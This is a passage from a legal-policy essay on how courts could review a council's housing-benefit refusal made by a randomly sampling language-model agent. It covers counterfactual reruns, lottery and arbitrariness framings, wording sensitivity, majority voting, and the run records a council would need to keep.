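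The inference also favours the original outcome. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this kind of reconstruction always raises the probability of the word the model actually produced. An ordinary rerun without the note would refuse the claim 15 percent of the time, but a reconstruction that starts from the original refusal would refuse it 37.5 percent of the time (15 out of 40), which favours the council.

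If an agent reasons over hundreds of words, reusing the random numbers may also be little more informative about the claimant's refusal than an ordinary rerun. Once two texts differ, the same random number helps to choose a word in a different sentence, and there is no particular reason to pair those two choices. Chatzi and colleagues had a small Llama model write a story about a captain called Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and kept the same random numbers. The new story began almost identically, but Maeve got her lost love back, while Lyra ended up alone. In their tests on two small models, reusing the numbers did keep the new text closer to the original on average.

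Still, the agent fits Tian and Pearl's theory better than most of the cases they had in mind. Their formulas treat chance as fixed but unknown conditions, and they warn that this fails where events are random by nature, as in quantum physics. A computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed calculation. So if the sampling program is known and the server adds numbers in a fixed order, there is a definite answer to what the program would have done with the same random numbers and no note, even if the council has thrown away the information needed to find it.

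### A draw from a lottery

A court could review the odds of approval instead of the single run. On this description, the council decided to give claims like hers a 60 percent chance, and her refusal was one result of that policy.

American courts punish judges who decide by chance. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) describes the case of Helen Brown, a Michigan family judge. A father and his children's grandparents couldn't agree on who should have the children on Christmas Eve. The arguments were equally good, so Brown flipped a coin. The state's highest court censured her, although she also faced an unrelated charge. But courts have been much more tolerant of lotteries run by other officials, and Samaha found almost no case that struck down an official decision for being deliberately randomised. The 1969 Vietnam War draft lottery was challenged before a federal judge on the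 grounds that it hadn't been random enough.

This pattern doesn't help the council, even though the council isn't a court. Lotteries like the draft share out a burden or benefit that only some people can receive, among people with roughly equal claims. The council could defend a lottery for the vacant flat this way if two households had equally strong claims. Housing benefit is different, because paying one tenant doesn't mean refusing another, and the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions. Samaha notes that requiring a party to prove her case is plainly different from giving her a 50 percent chance whatever she proves. A tenant who has proved that her absence was temporary should receive the benefit, not a 60 percent chance of it, and a tenant who hasn't proved this shouldn't have that chance.

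The council could reply that she would face a lottery anyway if it assigned claims at random to officials who disagree. Samaha accepts that assigning cases to judges by lot makes some outcomes random, but he defends the practice because it shares out the best judges fairly, respects the mix of judges that the appointments process has produced, and helps researchers learn how judges differ. These arguments don't help the council much, because copies of one agent don't differ in ability and nobody appointed a mix of strict and lenient runs. Random draws help researchers study the agent, but they can learn as much from test runs that decide nobody's claim.

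Lotteries can also have unequal odds. Samaha mentions Georgia's land lottery of 1832, which doubled the chances of veterans, orphans and some others. Whoever chose those odds could defend them, but nobody at the council chose 60 percent, and that figure depends on things that no official could defend. The note about the appointment lowers the claimant's chance by 25 percentage points, and swapping two sentences would lower it by another 20.

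The lottery description could therefore help the claimant more than the council. A lottery treats people alike only if people with equal claims have equal odds, so she could challenge the odds without proving anything about her own run. Choosing a remedy would be harder, because a new run would still be a lottery. If the court ordered the council to delete the note and run the agent again, she would have an 85 percent chance of a grant.

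### No reason at all

Finally, a court could hold that the refusal had no reason and was arbitrary. The agent grants the identical file in most runs, and those runs differ from hers only in the random draws. Changing the draws is the clearest example of an irrelevant change, because the file stays the same.

The effect of sentence order counts against the agent, but it is weaker evidence for this claimant. The council ran her file in wording A, and wording B would have made a refusal more likely. The Tian and Pearl bounds on the probability that wording A was necessary for her refusal run from 0 to 100 percent, so she can't use the reruns to blame the wording.

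In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and colleagues proposed a measure for this kind of arbitrariness in simpler programs that sort people into two groups. They trained many versions of a program on slightly different samples of data and measured how often two versions agreed about the same person. For some people, the versions disagreed so often that the result was effectively arbitrary, and in those cases the researchers had the program give no answer. If their measure were applied to runs instead of versions, the claimant's file would score 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A council that followed their method would send her file to an official.

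The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a single arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anybody, but that arbitrariness becomes a serious problem when the same system shuts the same people out of many opportunities. One remedy is to add randomness, so that people who lose in one place might win in another. By this reasoning, the council's agent is less troubling at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, where a tenant whose file has the wrong wording would lose at every council that used the agent. But Creel and Hellman allow that an arbitrary decision can wrong someone in special circumstances, and a public body's duty to decide under set legal conditions looks like one.

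*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how often irrelevant changes alter a decision about money. Two models rewrote American consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education, income and location. The models were told to keep all the facts. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev (a model that returns probabilities) then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. On 1,000 complaints, the average differences between groups of writers were under half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about payment 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. An audit that compared only the group averages would have missed most of this instability.

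The council's best reply comes from the same experiment. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when Priest added a documented bank error to a complaint than when he changed the complaint to blame the customer. An agent can therefore respond strongly to relevant facts and still change its answer in close cases. The council could say that the facts of the claim made it a close case and that chance decided the outcome. That would be a fair description of the agent, but it gives no reason why the claim was decided against the claimant.

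A court that took this approach would have to decide how much instability is too much. With GPT-4o-mini, two versions disagreed 3.8 percent of the time, but 14.6 percent of the complaints had at least one version with a different decision about payment. Trying more versions would reveal more disagreement, so a determined lawyer could probably make a large share of decisions look arbitrary. It would be better to test what share of runs reach the other outcome than whether any run does, and the claimant's file would fail any sensible form of that test.

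The temperature setting would also affect which description fits. At temperature 1, the refusal looks like the result of a lottery. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, and the order of two sentences decides the claim instead. The council could therefore replace one legal problem with the other by changing the temperature, which the law doesn't treat as important.

### What the council would have to keep

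Each description requires a different record, and the council would have to create much of it before anybody complained.

| Description | What the court needs |
| --- | --- |
| The council's own reason | The prompt, the instructions to staff, evidence of who checked the output, and the council's grounds for choosing and trusting the model |
| The reason the agent wrote | The letter, the full text of the run that decided the claim, and a list of all other runs on the file |
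| Whatever changes the refusal rate | The exact input, the model version, the settings, and reruns that change one fact at a time. To examine the single run, the court also needs the random-number states and the sampling program |
| A lottery | Enough reruns to estimate the odds on this file and on similar ones, and the council's justification for those odds |
| No reason | Reruns of the same file, both unchanged and with irrelevant changes |

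Priest's experiment is a useful model for the reruns. He scored some texts twice without changes, gave Jev the possible remedies in every order, and used two different models to rewrite the complaints, to separate these sources of variation. He also changed facts that should matter, to check that the systems responded. He fixed his main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on complaints he had not used before. A court could require the same of experts, since otherwise each side could keep rewording the file until the agent produced the result that side wanted.

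The parties would probably argue over whether a rewording had changed the facts. Priest asked two other models to check a sample of his rewrites. One found significant factual changes in 3.3 percent of them and the other in 11.7 percent, and they seldom agreed on which ones. When he excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged or that had changed a dollar amount, disagreement between GPT-4o-mini's decisions fell only from 5.0 to 4.7 percent. In a dispute over one claim, lawyers could read every rewording themselves, which would be more reliable.

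If the council hasn't kept the records, it can most easily defend a description based on the letter, because only the letter remains. A court should be wary of rewarding the council for failing to keep records. Ascher suggests that a model may be unsuitable for a task if the agency can't practicably determine whether the model's output is accurate and reliable. On that view, missing records would count against the council's use of the agent, even if the letter gave a lawful ground.

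### Majority votes and chosen runs

The council might try to avoid the problem by running the agent several times and following the majority. With five runs, the claimant would still lose about 32 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single run. A vote of 101 runs, as in the earlier example, leaves almost nothing in her case to chance. It also removes the effect of the note, because the agent refuses in fewer than half the runs with or without it.

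Voting could magnify the effect of such a note on a tenant with a weaker claim, just as it can magnify the effect of wording. Suppose the agent refuses her claim in 55 percent of runs with the note and 30 percent without it. If the agent decided by majority vote over 101 runs, it would refuse her claim about 84 percent of the time with the note and almost never without it. The note's effect would grow from 25 percentage points to about 84.

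Priest found little benefit from voting over different wordings. He had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each complaint in three standard styles, decide each version separately and follow the majority. The chance that two versions of a complaint would get different decisions about payment fell from 4.1 to 3.6 percent, which could be due to chance. Using a single standard style removed most of the differences in GPT-4o-mini's decisions between groups of writers, but it didn't clearly make individual decisions more stable, and it reversed two of the group differences in Jev.

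A council that is allowed to rerun its agent could also keep the answer it prefers. If an official wanted to refuse the claimant and ran her file up to five times, the chance of at least one refusal would be 92 percent. The refusal would come with a sensible letter and a complete log of its run, so a court that reviewed only that run would find nothing wrong.

If an official runs the model several times and chooses among the answers, a court should look for the council's own reason, because the official's choice decided the outcome. This would resemble the US census case, in which officials looked for a rationale after the Secretary had made up his mind. The official might have an honest motive, for example if the first run had overlooked a document. That would still be the official's own reason for rejecting the first answer, and the council should put it in the letter.

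The council could prevent most of this by fixing the number of runs and the rule for ties before it opens a file, and by having the software log every run, including those that staff discard. Courts should expect the same from a claimant's expert, who could otherwise run the file many times and show the judge only those that ended in a grant.
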